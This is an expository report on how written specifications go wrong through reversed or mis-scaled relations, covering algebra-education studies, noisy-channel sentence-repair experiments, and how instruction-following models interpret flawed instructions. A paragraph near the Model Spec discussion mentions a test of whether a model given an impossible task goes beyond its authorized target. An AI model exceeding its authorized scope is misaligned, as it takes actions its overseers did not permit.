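# Flawed specifications: charitable human reading and literal machine execution

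## The written text, the intended meaning and who acts on them

A specification is any text, formula or code used to tell a person or a machine what its writer wants. Recipes, prescriptions, spreadsheet formulas and programs that assign hospital beds are all specifications. Every specification has a literal content, which is what it means by the rules of its language, and an intended meaning, which is what the writer wanted it to mean. The two usually coincide, and then nobody has a reason to distinguish them.

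The written text and the intended meaning differ when the writer makes a slip. A reversal error states a relation the wrong way round, through swapped quantities, a flipped sign, a reversed inequality, or "maximize" in place of "minimize". An everyday example is a milk carton labelled "keep above 5 °C" when the dairy meant below. A proportion error, also called a scale error, has the right direction but the wrong size, because of a wrong unit, factor or weight. A cook makes one by copying "one teaspoon of salt" as "one tablespoon". The dish does need salt, but it gets three times the right amount.

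In both cases the intention is sound but the text misstates it. A rough test for this kind of error is to show the writer what would happen if the text were followed literally. The dairy would immediately say that it meant the opposite. A writer who still wants the result has not made this kind of error, even if the idea is bad.

### Wrong, ambiguous and incomplete texts

A wrong specification is definite but mistaken, an ambiguous one has several readings, and an incomplete one omits a point that matters. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave, contains an example of each. In the ambiguous example, a user asks the assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. The words could mean either tidying or deleting. In the incomplete example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London and gives dates and a district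 for the hotel, but no budget. In OpenAI's recommended answer, the assistant proposes a ceiling of $4,000 and waits for approval before booking anything. The wrong specification is a message in which the user has forgotten a "not". It has a single reading and no gap, but it means the opposite of what the user wanted.

A careful reader can see that an ambiguous text has two readings, and can notice the missing budget in an incomplete one, but a wrong text may show no sign of its error. "Keep above 5 °C" would be a mistake on a milk carton and good advice on a box of bananas, so a reader needs to know something about milk and bananas to tell which it is.

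Formal languages solve only part of this problem. The rules of a programming language remove most ambiguity because they normally settle which reading the machine will use, and the software that translates programs into machine instructions rejects many incomplete ones. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in his late-1970s essay *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, counted it as real progress that many silly mistakes in newer programming languages produced error messages instead of wrong answers. But he added that the underlying machine could still carry out nonsense. A reversed inequality, for example, is as grammatical as the right one, so it produces no error message.

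These distinctions are not always clear. When a text contains a wrong line next to a right one, the contradiction may reveal the mistake. OpenAI lists both contradictory information and the forgotten "not" as evidence that a user "mistyped or misremembered something".

### From the writer to the reader, executor or optimizer

A writer produces a text, and a person or machine acts on it. Before that, a reviewer may check the text, as a pharmacist does with a prescription or a programmer does with a colleague's code. Reviewers may also read the text afterwards to find out why something went wrong.

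A person who acts on a specification brings some knowledge of the subject and often corrects an error without noticing it. Silent repair means acting on what one judges the writer to have meant, without telling anyone that the text means something else. Flagged repair is the same correction, reported to the writer. Over-correction means changing a correct specification because it looks wrong. For example, a shop assistant might take a "do not refrigerate" label on bananas for a misprint and put them in the fridge.

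A literal executor is a program that carries out the literal content once, as written. If a customer types 1,000 into a bank's payment form when she meant 100, and the money is in the account, the bank's computer pays out 1,000, neither increasing nor reducing her error.

An optimizer searches many possible actions or policies (rules for choosing actions) for the one that scores best on a written objective. In a car's route planner, for example, the programmer specifies how to score a route, by minutes or by distance, and the optimizer finds the route. The writer of an objective therefore states only how to compare results, not what to do. A mistake in the objective affects every comparison, and the highest-scoring action may be one the writer never imagined.

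In machine learning, the objective is often a reward function, the formula or code that scores a system's behaviour. Training pushes the system to maximize that score. Someone who wants a simulated robot to walk might award a point for every metre it moves forward. Over many attempts, training shifts the robot towards whatever movements collect the most points. Engineers maximize a reward but minimize a loss, and a minus sign converts one into the other, so it is easy to get the sign wrong.

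An instruction-following model is a large language model trained to carry out requests written in ordinary language. It first learns from a very large body of text to produce likely continuations, and further training then turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. The model can act on a text itself, much as a human reader would, but people also use it to write the code that a literal executor or an optimizer then runs, and to review code that others have written.

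Writers sometimes forget whether they are writing for a person or a machine. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described persistent misunderstandings among beginners from primary school to college age, whatever programming language they were learning. He suggested that these misunderstandings stem from what he called a "superbug", the default assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can work out what the programmer means. It is reasonable to expect a human reader to work out what is meant, and beginners seem to expect the same of the machine. Professional programmers know that no such mind exists, which may make them more careful, but they can still type a plus where a minus belongs.

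### A clinic with ten slots

A small example brings the pieces together. A clinic has 10 free slots tomorrow and 30 requests for them, 10 from urgent patients and 20 from routine ones, so it has to turn 20 people away. The manager considers it five times as bad to turn away an urgent patient as a routine one and writes this down as a cost to minimize:

5U + R

U is the number of urgent patients the clinic turns away, and R is the number of routine patients it turns away. The manager could get this line wrong in at least four ways.

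| What the manager writes | Kind of error | The same thing in words |
|---|---|---|
| Minimize U + 5R | Reversal: the weight sits on the wrong group | Turning away one routine patient is as bad as turning away five urgent ones |
| Minimize 0.5U + R | Proportion: the weight is ten times too small | Turning away an urgent patient is half as bad as turning away a routine one |
| Minimize 50U + R | Proportion: the weight is ten times too large | Turning away one urgent patient is as bad as turning away fifty routine ones |
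| Maximize 5U + R | Reversal: "maximize" for "minimize" | The more patients the clinic turns away the better, and urgent ones count most |

Suppose the manager puts one of these into words and gives it to an experienced receptionist. She would read "maximize" as "minimize", because no clinic sets out to turn patients away. With U + 5R, she would probably suspect that the manager had swapped the two groups, since she knows what "urgent" means, and she would keep offering slots to the urgent patients first.

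The version with 0.5U would strike her as odd for much the same reason, although the manager made a different kind of mistake. The misplaced decimal point only reduces the weight on urgent patients, but it reduces it below R's weight of 1, which reverses the order of priority. She could not tell from the note whether the manager meant 5, 2 or 50. At the desk she doesn't need to, because she already knows from the word "urgent" whom to call first.

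She would most likely not notice the error in 50U + R, because it puts urgent patients first, as she would have done anyway, and the large number looks like emphasis. She would do what the manager wanted but leave the wrong figure on file.

Her repairs rest on an assumption about the clinic that could be false. If a hospital next door sees every urgent patient the clinic turns away, the manager might mean U + 5R exactly as written, and the receptionist's correction would defeat a sensible policy. She could find out by asking. An ordinary scheduling program that receives the same line has no experience of the desk and no understanding of what "urgent" means, so it has no basis for questioning the formula and no reason to ask.

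### The thesis, and the question that language models raise

This report tests the thesis that errors of this kind are harmless while a person repairs them but have consequences once a machine acts on the text. Dijkstra described people who, from the early days of computing, blamed the machine for strictly obeying instructions even when "a moment's thought" would have revealed an obvious mistake. They hoped for more sensible machines.

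Either half of the thesis could be false, or true only within limits. The first half assumes that people repair the error, but the receptionist missed the factor of ten in 50U + R, and a new colleague afraid of the manager might follow U + 5R to the letter. The second half may not hold either, because a machine might act on a wrong weight and still reach the decision that the right weight would have given, and engineers can build in checks that stop an absurd entry before it does harm. The thesis therefore needs evidence on how often readers repair errors and on what machines do with the errors that reach them.

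When people silently correct a flawed specification, the error stays in the text, and a machine may later execute it literally. Suppose a clinic's formula for prioritizing patients is backwards, but the receptionist always books the urgent patients first. The manager never learns of the mistake. Years later the clinic buys scheduling software and someone copies the formula from the old note. The error then takes effect for the first time, because the software now applies the formula instead of the receptionist who used to correct it.

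Instruction-following models complicate this picture because they are machines that do interpret, and their makers have written guidance on how they should do it. OpenAI tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. When a user may have made a mistake, the model should lean towards asking before it takes any action that could have bad consequences. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, says the model should take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and look for the most plausible interpretation. When Claude fixes one bug in a user's code and notices others, it should point them out without necessarily fixing them, which is close to flagged repair.

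These rules might not lead a model to ask the manager about the clinic's formula. OpenAI wants models to request confirmation before costly actions, but a model might not count rewriting one line of a formula as costly. Askell and colleagues want Claude to ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but U + 5R looks unambiguous unless the reader already suspects that the manager meant something else.

Rules of this sort also describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from how they do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec partly a target and acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully match it. It also expects ambiguity to do more harm as models become more capable and act more on their own. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to instructions that are wrong rather than ambiguous, since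 these give a model less reason to stop and ask.

Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 "takes the instructions literally", whereas earlier models read them loosely or skipped parts, and warns that prompts written for those models can now give unexpected results. OpenAI also describes GPT-5.5 as reading prompts literally and thoroughly, but it claims "substantial improvements in understanding user intent" for the later GPT-6 Astra. dev.ua's *GPT-6 Astra asks questions more often and listens better to instructions*, which reports on one practitioner's summary of OpenAI's prompting guide, adds that the model is more likely to ask when important information is missing.

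None of this shows what a model does with a reversed formula. A model that follows wording closely may only have stopped skipping the third item on a list, which is little evidence of whether it would question a swapped weight. Asking about missing information is a response to an incomplete text, and a reversed formula can have nothing missing. OpenAI describes a test next to its claim about intent, but that test measures whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. A model can stay within its target while it carries out a backwards instruction.

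It is still unclear whether instruction-following models bring back the receptionist's repair or make the errors harder to see. Dijkstra expected trouble, writing that the naturalness of our native tongues comes down to the ease of making "statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He admitted that his doubts about machines that take instructions in ordinary language were partly a gut feeling, and he had no such machine to try. People now have them, and the possible outcomes are fairly concrete. Given the manager's U + 5R and a request to build the schedule, a model might correct the formula, with or without mentioning it. It might also turn the formula as written into clean, working code, which the manager would find harder to check than the original short line.

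## How people write relations backwards or at the wrong size

The clinic manager who wrote U + 5R is fictional, but real people make very similar mistakes. Researchers in mathematics education have studied one of them since 1979, when Kaput and Clement wrote to a journal about what is now called the students-and-professors problem. The task is to write an equation for the statement "There are six times as many students as professors at this university", using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors.

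The correct equation is S = 6P. The usual wrong answer is 6S = P, which looks plausible because the six is next to the students, as it is in the sentence. If a university has 10 professors and 60 students, S and 6P are both 60, but 6S is 360 while P is 10. Anyone who used the wrong equation to calculate the number of students from 10 professors would get 10/6, or fewer than two.

That answer is too small by a factor of 36, because the reversed equation divides by six where it should multiply. When the ratio is close to one, a reversal causes a smaller error and is harder to spot. In another problem from the same research, four people order cheesecake for every five who order strudel. If 100 people order strudel, 80 order cheesecake, so the correct equation is 5C = 4S. The reversed equation, 4C = 5S, gives 125. Someone who saw only the 125 might well mistake it for a bad estimate.

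### How often people reverse the relation

Clement, Lochhead and Monk (1981) gave the students-and-professors problem to engineering students. *Styles Of Thinking* (Ehrlich, Soloway and Abbott, 1982) reports that 63% answered it correctly, and *Insights into the reversal error* (Soneira, Bansilal and Govender, 2021) reports that 68% of the wrong answers were 6S = P. If both figures describe the same group, about a quarter of the students wrote the relation backwards. Only 27% got the cheesecake problem right.

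Other samples did worse. *POETIC*, by Kim, Phang and colleagues, describes a tool for training people out of the error and reviews earlier research. According to that review, Clement (1982), in *Algebra word problem solutions*, found success rates between 34% and 63% on the original problem. The review puts the usual failure rate among college students at roughly 40%, counting every kind of wrong answer. Wollman (1983), in *Determining the Sources of Error in a Translation from Sentence to Equation*, estimated that at least one college student in three is likely to make the reversal error specifically.

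Most of these people probably understood the sentence. In *How Important is the Reversal Error in Algebra?*, Lopez-Real tested 577 secondary pupils in Hong Kong. One group read that a college had 10 times as many students as teachers. Asked how many students there would be with 7 teachers, 97% answered correctly. Only 66% of them could then write the equation, so many pupils who understood the relation wrote it incorrectly.

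### Why the equation comes out backwards

One explanation is that people copy the order of the words. "Six times as many students as professors" becomes 6S = P, with the second "as" turned into the equals sign. Rewording the sentence so that copying gives the right equation does help. For example, "the number of students is six times the number of professors" copies straight into S = 6P. Soneira and colleagues gave 12 statements to 211 Spanish and 79 South African trainee primary teachers. Copying the word order produced a reversed equation for half of the statements and the right one for the other half. Word order explained some of the reversals in both countries. But copying is not the whole cause, because several earlier studies found that students still reverse the relation when copying would have given the correct answer.

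Lopez-Real found that subtler differences in wording also affect how often pupils reverse an equation. When pupils had to turn "s is 4 times t" into an equation, 21 of 191 reversed it, but none of the 194 given "4 times t is the same as s" did. Copying word by word gives a correct equation in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. Lopez-Real suggests that readers take in a sentence in chunks. In the similar sentence "p is 6 more than q", a pupil may treat "p is 6 more" as complete and write p + 6. The reworded versions separate the number from the letter that a pupil might wrongly attach it to.

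Another explanation is that students treat the letters as labels. In "3 feet = 1 yard", people read the words as names of units, not as variables. A student who reads S as "students" in the same way can write 6S = P and mean that six students go with one professor. Kim and colleagues interviewed ten engineering students while they worked on such problems, and all those who made the reversal treated the letters as labels for objects. The sample was very small, and other evidence is less favourable. Two studies that Soneira and colleagues review found no difference in the number of reversals when neutral letters such as x and y replaced S and P, although the change should weaken the habit. This doesn't rule out the explanation, since a student can use x as a label for students too. The explanation fits the 21 pupils who reversed "s is 4 times t" less well, because their problem had no objects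 to label.

Clement and his colleagues also described a "static comparison", in which the student pictures a large group beside a small one and writes an equation that looks like the picture, with the six on the side of the larger group. A student quoted by Ehrlich and colleagues explained the statement as "six students to one professor", pointing to 6S for the students and 1P for the professors. The correct equation expresses an operation, multiplying the number of professors by six to get the number of students, rather than depicting the groups.

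If a mental picture causes the error, adding a real picture might make things worse. In an early experiment by Sims-Knight and Kaput (1983), 60.4% of undergraduates got the problem wrong when it came with pictures, against 37% without them, according to Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' own diagram of pigs and cows also made students more likely to reverse the relation. Later work on visual aids has been more encouraging, so the kind of picture probably matters.

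Soneira and colleagues tested the static comparison in another way. If it explains reversals, they should become rarer as the quantities become harder to picture. Six workers beside one manager are easy to picture, six measures of water are harder, and a density six times as great can hardly be pictured at all. The theory helped explain the Spanish trainees' results but not those of the South Africans, who hardly ever reversed a relation and so left little to explain. Some of the South Africans wrote equations that made no sense in the situation, which suggests that this subgroup had a weaker grasp of algebra, although the South Africans as a whole did better than the Spanish trainees.

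Carelessness must play some part. Across six studies, Wollman found that the main sources of the error included haste, not thinking to check the equation, and not basing it on meaning. Lopez-Real's results from Hong Kong support this. He asked some pupils to express the number of students for N teachers before writing the full equation, and 14% of them reversed it, compared with 32% of those who went straight to the equation. He thinks the extra question slowed the pupils down and made them consider what the sentence meant.

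But haste does not explain why so many people make the same mistake. Careless students could just as easily write S + 6 = P or drop the six. It seems more likely that the word order or the mental picture produces the reversed equation and that haste keeps people from noticing it. Checking doesn't always correct the error. Kim and colleagues asked their interviewees to write pairs of numbers that fitted the sentence, such as 6 students and 1 professor. All of them did so correctly, but most still wrote a wrong equation afterwards. Comparing the equation with the numbers helped six students correct it, but one student first responded to the mismatch by changing his numbers.

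The list of errors may not be complete. *The Students–Professors Problem*, a later study of Danish upper secondary students, gave 296 of them a task that went from the situation to the mathematics and 658 a task that went the other way. It reproduced the reversal error and identified types of error that earlier studies had not reported. Its explanation treats interpreting the sentence as partly a mathematical task, so it does not fully separate language from mathematics. That fits the results from Hong Kong, where changing the wording also seemed to change how pupils thought about the relation.

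### Writing a program instead of an equation

Soloway, Lochhead and Clement (1982) asked whether people make fewer mistakes when they write for a computer. They gave some engineering undergraduates the usual task and asked others to write a short program in BASIC, a simple programming language, that would calculate the number of students from the number of professors. Both versions require the relation S = 6P. More students got it right when writing the program. *Computational Thinking* (THE Journal, 2018), which includes Soloway's later account of the work, reports the difference as significant at p < .005, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 trials. The students wrote their programs on paper and never ran them, so the computer caught no errors for them.

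In follow-up interviews, some students who had failed to write the equation wrote a correct program within minutes. THE Journal describes several possible reasons, all of which had some support from the interviews. In BASIC, the equals sign is an instruction to calculate the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left, so a student can't use it to mean "goes with". Programmers also learn to try specific numbers and to break a calculation into steps. When the problem said that 11 people drank beer for every 6 who drank hard liquor, some students multiplied the number of beer drinkers by 6 on one line and divided by 11 on the next. BASIC also requires an explicit multiplication sign, which may remind the writer that the letter stands for a number.

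The original instructions for the program differed from those for the equation, so the wording might have caused the improvement. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore added a version that asked for a mathematical function to calculate the number of cheesecakes from the number of strudels. Each student saw only one version.

| What students had to write | Correct, with programming experience | Correct, without it |
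|---|---|---|
| Equation | 48 of 111 (43%) | 73 of 122 (60%) |
| Function | 71 of 103 (69%) | 82 of 122 (67%) |
| Program | 77 of 99 (78%) | not tested |

For students who had taken a programming course, asking for a calculation brought most of the benefit, and the remaining gap between function and program was not statistically significant. For students who had not, the new wording made no significant difference. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that procedural wording helps only people with some programming experience.

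In the paper's table, the programmers did much worse than the non-programmers on the plain equation, which makes the programmers' improvement look larger. The paper does not discuss this. In a separate test of 17 problems, none with procedural wording, 32 people who had just finished a programming course averaged 75%, while 28 non-programmers with similar mathematical experience averaged 64.5%. Programming may well help, but the two results are hard to reconcile. THE Journal also cites a 1987 review by Salomon and Perkins, who found that programming skills are unlikely to carry over to other kinds of problem unless someone teaches students how to apply them.

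A more precise language reduced the number of errors, but 22 of the 99 programmers who wrote a program still got the relation wrong, and a machine could run their incorrect programs.

### Errors of size

Proportion errors have more varied causes. In a unit error, the number may be accurate. A child who weighs 20 kilograms weighs about 44 pounds. If a nurse enters 44 in a field meant for kilograms and the dose is 15 milligrams per kilogram, the calculation gives 660 milligrams instead of 300. The nurse read the scale correctly and understood how the dose depends on weight, but assumed the field took pounds. Anyone who makes the same assumption will repeat the mistake.

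A misplaced decimal point is more often a slip of the hand or eye. The writer knows that the dose is 0.5 milligrams but types 5, or writes 1.0 with a point so faint that it reads as 10. The result is ten times too large or too small, or a hundred times if the point moves two places. Unlike a reversal, which has a typical form because a way of thinking produces it, a lost decimal point doesn't show how the writer understood the dose.

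A person can choose a bad weight without making a slip. When the clinic manager gave urgent patients a weight of 5, she had no scale for measuring it, and on another day she might have written 3 or 8. Even 50 would be an error only if she objected to the schedules it produced.

These differences make proportion errors hard to count. In the algebra studies, everyone answers the same question and the researcher knows the correct answer, so a failure rate is easy to calculate. Hospitals record tenfold errors in prescriptions, but they often learn of one only because a pharmacist caught it. The count can rise because pharmacists are checking more carefully, even if doctors are making no more of these errors. With weights, there may be no correct number to compare against, so an error rate would mean little.

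Lopez-Real measured a similar error. Pupils saw a table in which 8 kilograms of clothing made a full suitcase of 13 kilograms, 10 made 15, and so on. The empty suitcase weighed 5 kilograms, so the correct equation was P = Q + 5, with Q for the clothing and P for the full suitcase. Of the 577 pupils, 203 got it wrong, but only 26 of them reversed the relation. The most common mistake was some version of P = 8Q/13. In that equation the suitcase still gets heavier with more clothes, but 8 kilograms of clothing would give a full suitcase of less than 5 kilograms. Lopez-Real suspects that the table made pupils expect multiplication, perhaps because they had met that kind of relation most often. If so, habit can cause errors of size as well as reversals.

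### From algebra students to people who write objectives

Almost all of this evidence comes from students and pupils doing short algebra exercises. The evidence closest to people who write objectives for machines comes from Kim and colleagues, who observed the same difficulty among third-year engineering students building optimization models. These models contain an objective and constraints, which every solution must satisfy. If a hospital needs at least four nurses for every doctor, the constraint is N ≥ 4D, which requires at least 48 nurses for 12 doctors. The reversed constraint, 4N ≥ D, requires only three. Kim and colleagues do not say how many of their students made such errors.

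It is also unclear how far the proposed causes apply to weights, because none of these experiments asked anyone to write a cost or a reward. The label error could plausibly explain the clinic manager's mistake. She might think "one urgent patient equals five routine ones", just as one yard equals three feet, write U = 5R, and then keep the five with R when she writes the cost as U + 5R.

The classroom rates may overstate how often professionals make this mistake. Lopez-Real points out that pupils in such tests have little stake in the answer, often have no chance to reconsider it, and have no further use for the equation. An engineer usually needs the model to work and can try it on a few cases before relying on it. But she may have to write dozens of relations instead of one. Even if she reversed only one relation in a hundred, and her mistakes were independent, a model with fifty relations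 would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one reversal.

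## How a human reader repairs a wrong sentence

A person who reads a sentence that states a relation backwards may still act on the right one. Psychologists of language have studied such repairs mostly with odd sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Literally, this means that the candle received the daughter, but many readers take it to mean that the daughter received the candle.

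The best-developed explanation is noisy-channel inference. On this account, a reader works out the intended sentence by considering both how plausible each candidate is and how easily it could have been garbled into the sentence on the page. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication over unreliable channels.

### The formula

Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rational Sentence Interpretation in Mandarin Chinese*, write it as:

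P(sᵢ | sₚ) ∝ P(sᵢ) × P(sᵢ → sₚ)

Here sₚ is the sentence the reader perceives and sᵢ is a sentence the writer may have intended. The left-hand side is the probability that the writer meant sᵢ, given that the reader saw sₚ. P(sᵢ) is the prior probability, or how likely the reader would have thought sᵢ before seeing the text, given what she knows about the world and the language. P(sᵢ → sₚ) is the probability that the reader would perceive sₚ when the writer meant sᵢ, because of a mistake in writing or reading. The reader's assumptions about such mistakes are her error model.

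The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A candidate's probability is the product of its two terms, divided by the sum of those products over all candidates. The text as written is always one of the candidates.

Suppose a receptionist finds a note that reads "Book routine patients before urgent ones". Before reading it, she would have thought the opposite instruction 1,000 times more likely. She also assumes that writers swap two terms 1 time in 50. Both numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation.

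| What the manager meant | Prior (relative) | Chance of producing this note | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients first | 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 95% |
| Routine patients first | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 5% |

She should therefore book the urgent patients first. If her numbers are right, about one in twenty such repairs will be wrong, because the manager meant the note as written.

Suppose a new employee at a glue factory reads "Score each sample as 2 × tack + 3 × shear". He has no idea which property matters more, so both orders of the weights are equally likely before he reads the formula. Afterwards, the written order has a probability of 98% and the swapped order 2%. He should apply the formula as written, even if the chemist who wrote it swapped the weights by mistake.

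On this account, a reader repairs a reversal only when the literal content is implausible to her. With a swap rate of 1 in 50, the sensible reading has to be 49 times likelier than the literal one beforehand for the two to end up equally likely. If she expected as many reversals as researchers found among algebra students, and so assumed that writers reverse a relation one time in four, it would have to be only three times likelier. When the two readings are equally likely beforehand, as they are for the man at the glue factory, the probability of the repaired reading equals the swap rate, so he would favor that reading only if he believed that writers get the order wrong more often than right.

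Proportion errors are harder to repair because there are more candidates for what the writer meant. If the receptionist is sure that the weight on urgent patients is too small, but thinks the manager could equally well have meant 2, 3, 5 or 10, each of those gets at most a quarter of the probability. The formula also explains why she would miss a mistaken weight of 50, because it is plausible when read literally.

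### How often readers repair odd sentences

Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi (2013), in *Rational integration of noisy evidence and prior semantic expectations in sentence interpretation*, tested several predictions of this account by asking people recruited online to read a sentence and answer a yes-or-no question about it. After "The mother gave the candle the daughter", for example, the question was whether the daughter had received something. "No" follows the literal content, while "yes" means the participant has in effect put back a missing "to".

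The sentences differed in the kind of mistake that would explain them. The rates below come from later summaries by Zhan and colleagues and by Bader and Meng in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference* (2025).

| What participants read | Slip that would explain it | Literal answers |
|---|---|---|
| The ball kicked the girl | Leaving out "was" and "by" | Over 90% |
| The girl was kicked by the ball | Adding "was" and "by" | Over 90% |
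| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | Adding "to" | About 60% |
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | Leaving out "to" | About 50% |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman | Adding "from" | 50–70% |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | Leaving out "from" | 50–70%, but lower than with "from" added |

*Language processing over a noisy channel* (Gibson, 2016) reports averages over a slightly larger set of constructions. Participants answered literally 93.4% of the time when a sensible sentence was two changes away, and 56.1% of the time when it was one change away. They were readier to believe that a writer had dropped a word (46.0% literal answers) than that a writer had added one (66.1%). The formula can explain this difference, because a writer can drop only one of the few words in the sentence but can add almost any word in the language, which makes any particular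 addition less likely.

For plausible sentences, over 90% of answers matched the literal meaning, so the participants could read the grammar. They departed from it when the literal meaning was implausible and a similar sentence made more sense.

The formula also predicts that readers will interpret the same sentence differently depending on the sentences around it, and they did. The experiment included 60 ordinary sentences as filler. When Gibson and his colleagues put small errors into 30 of them, such as a missing word or two words in the wrong order, literal answers to the one-change sentences fell from 56.1% to 42.7%. Seeing more mistakes apparently made readers more willing to assume another one.

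Adding more implausible sentences had the opposite effect. When their share rose from one in eight, as in the original experiments, to five in sixteen, literal answers increased from 56.1% to 72.6%. A reader who has just seen many implausible sentences has less reason to think the next one is a mistake. However, the version with more implausible sentences was also longer and had different participants, which weakens the comparison. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both differences and still found that people who saw more implausible sentences read them literally more often.

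How much people repair a sentence also seems to depend on what they expect of the writer or speaker. In an experiment Gibson describes, the same people recorded the odd sentences with and without a foreign accent. Listeners chose the sensible meaning more often when they heard the accent, by roughly 20% for sentences like the one about the candle and 15% for those like the one about the tax law. The accent made no significant difference for "The ball kicked the girl". Listeners seem to allow for more mistakes when they think the speaker is likely to make them. Readers may likewise repair a formula less when it comes from a respected engineer than when it comes from a trainee, although these experiments didn't test that.

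An average of about half can also mislead, because it may not describe any individual reader. Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025), in *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, point out that some participants in such experiments mostly give literal answers while others mostly give repaired ones. Whether a flawed instruction gets repaired may therefore depend on who reads it. Ryskin and colleagues' own study of 40 healthy adults again found that people made more repairs when the surrounding text contained errors.

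### Swapped words

The example closest to a reversal error is "The ball kicked the girl", in which two nouns have swapped places. Participants almost never repaired it, even though balls can't kick. This seems to count against the idea that people correct reversals whenever the result is absurd.

Later experiments suggest that readers do consider that a writer might have swapped two words. Zhan and colleagues describe a study by Poppels and Levy (2016) in which participants often took "The package fell from the floor to the table" to mean that it fell from the table to the floor. Repairing that sentence one word at a time would take four changes, so the readers probably assumed a swap. Zhan and colleagues' own experiments in Mandarin gave a similar ordering. Participants repaired a missing or an extra word most often, a swap across a preposition less often, and a swap across the main verb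 least often. One possible reason for the last result is that readers expect a writer to notice an error like "The ball kicked" before writing any further.

Bader and Meng examined swaps more closely in five experiments with German speakers. German is useful here because the word for "the" can show who does what. With the masculine nouns in these experiments, *der* marks the subject and *den* the object, so "Der Salat hat den Gärtner gegossen" means "The lettuce has watered the gardener". "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" means the same, with the object first. Both orders are correct, but subject-first order was about 6.8 times as frequent in a collection of German texts.

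A reader can repair either sentence by swapping the two nouns or by swapping *der* and *den*. Swapping the nouns leaves the word order unchanged, so it should appeal to readers equally in both sentences. Swapping *der* and *den* also changes which noun is the subject, which turns the rare word order into the common one or vice versa.

In the first experiment, 48 people answered questions about such sentences. They answered 99.2% correctly when the sentence was sensible and in the usual order, but only about 73% when it was absurd and had the object first. Absurd sentences in the usual order caused few errors. If readers had been undoing noun swaps, both kinds of absurd sentence should have caused about the same number of errors. Readers seem instead to have undone a swap of *der* and *den*, and only when this also produced the more common word order.

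The second experiment added passive sentences such as "The captain was overlooked by the rock", and people nearly always took them literally. The third varied the proportion of implausible sentences between 15% and 50%, and readers made more repairs when implausible sentences were rarer, as in the English experiments. At 15%, they repaired even a few passives and a few sentences in the usual order. Two reviewers of the paper objected that readers might have assumed a typing error, since *der* and *den* differ by one letter. In the fourth experiment, Bader and Meng therefore replaced *der* with *ein* ("a"), which looks quite different from *den*, and found no clear change in the number of repairs.

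In the fifth experiment, 36 people answered a question about each sentence and then had to correct the absurd ones. When answering, they again mostly took passives and sentences in the usual order literally. When correcting, they swapped the nouns in 78% of the sentences in the usual order and 80% of the passives. Swapping *der* and *den* would have fixed a sentence in the usual order with less typing, since only one letter changes in each word. For sentences with the object first, they swapped *der* and *den* 48% of the time and the nouns 38% of the time.

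So the same people left a noun swap alone while answering a question and undid it a moment later when asked for a correction. Bader and Meng explain this through the prior. Someone in an experiment who reads about a lettuce watering a gardener may well think the researchers wrote it on purpose, which makes the literal reading less unlikely. In the receptionist's example, if the sensible reading were only 10 times likelier beforehand instead of 1,000 times, its share would drop from 95% to about 17%. Readers who are asked for a correction know the sentence is wrong, so they no longer have this reason to accept it.

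The fifth experiment shows how people correct a sentence they have been told needs correcting, but not whether they would have found the error themselves. An earlier study by Ryskin and others, which Bader and Meng summarize, comes closer to testing that. Participants read 95 sentences presented as transcripts of someone's speech and were told only that some might contain errors. They corrected nearly all the implausible ones, and usually changed "The oven cleaned the grandmother" to "The grandmother cleaned the oven".

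People can evidently spot absurd reversals when they have a reason to look for them. Nobody has told an employee to look for mistakes in her manager's instruction, but she doesn't suspect, as a participant in an experiment might, that nonsense was written on purpose. The low repair rate for swapped nouns in question-answering experiments may therefore underestimate how often she would repair an absurd instruction. That rate is weaker evidence about swapped weights, because these are rarely as absurd as a sentence in which an oven cleans a grandmother.

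Readers can also depart from the text for reasons other than implausibility. In *It is not what you say but how you say it* (2024), Moshe Poliak and colleagues tested Russian sentences whose meaning was not implausible but whose word order put the object first. Participants often read them as if the order were the usual one, and how likely they were to do so depended on how many letters they would have had to change. An unusual form can be enough to make a reader swap the roles in a correct sentence, so people who write instructions run the risk that readers will over-correct them.

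### Repairs that readers do not notice

Most people see that something is wrong with the sentences about candles and ovens as soon as they reread them, but with some sentences they miss the error even on a second reading. The best-known example is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which Wason and Reich described in 1979. Most people take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored, however trivial.

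"No missile is too small to be banned" means that people should ban every missile, however small. By the same pattern, "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" means that people should ignore every head injury, however trivial, which is the opposite of what it seems to say. As an instruction to hospital staff it would be a reversal error, but the staff would very probably do the right thing anyway.

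Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) note in *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions* that readers often miss the clash and can need time to see it even after someone points it out. The wrong reading sometimes persists after researchers explain how such sentences work. Researchers call them depth-charge sentences, possibly because the realization comes late, like a bomb that sinks before it explodes.

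Across four experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that people misread such a sentence more often when the sensible meaning fitted better with what they knew about the world, and when a slip in writing could more easily have produced the sentence. For example, "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored" means what people usually understand, and it differs from the misread sentence in only a couple of small words. The noisy-channel formula predicts both results. The second is stronger evidence for it, since any theory in which readers rely on common sense would predict the first.

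Some linguists deny that there is an illusion. They argue that "too … to" has a second meaning after "no". If so, the sentence means what people take it to mean, and readers have nothing to repair. The linguists' main evidence is that such sentences turn up in ordinary texts. Zhang and colleagues object that ordinary texts also contain mistakes, and that nobody has found the second meaning in sentences without a negation.

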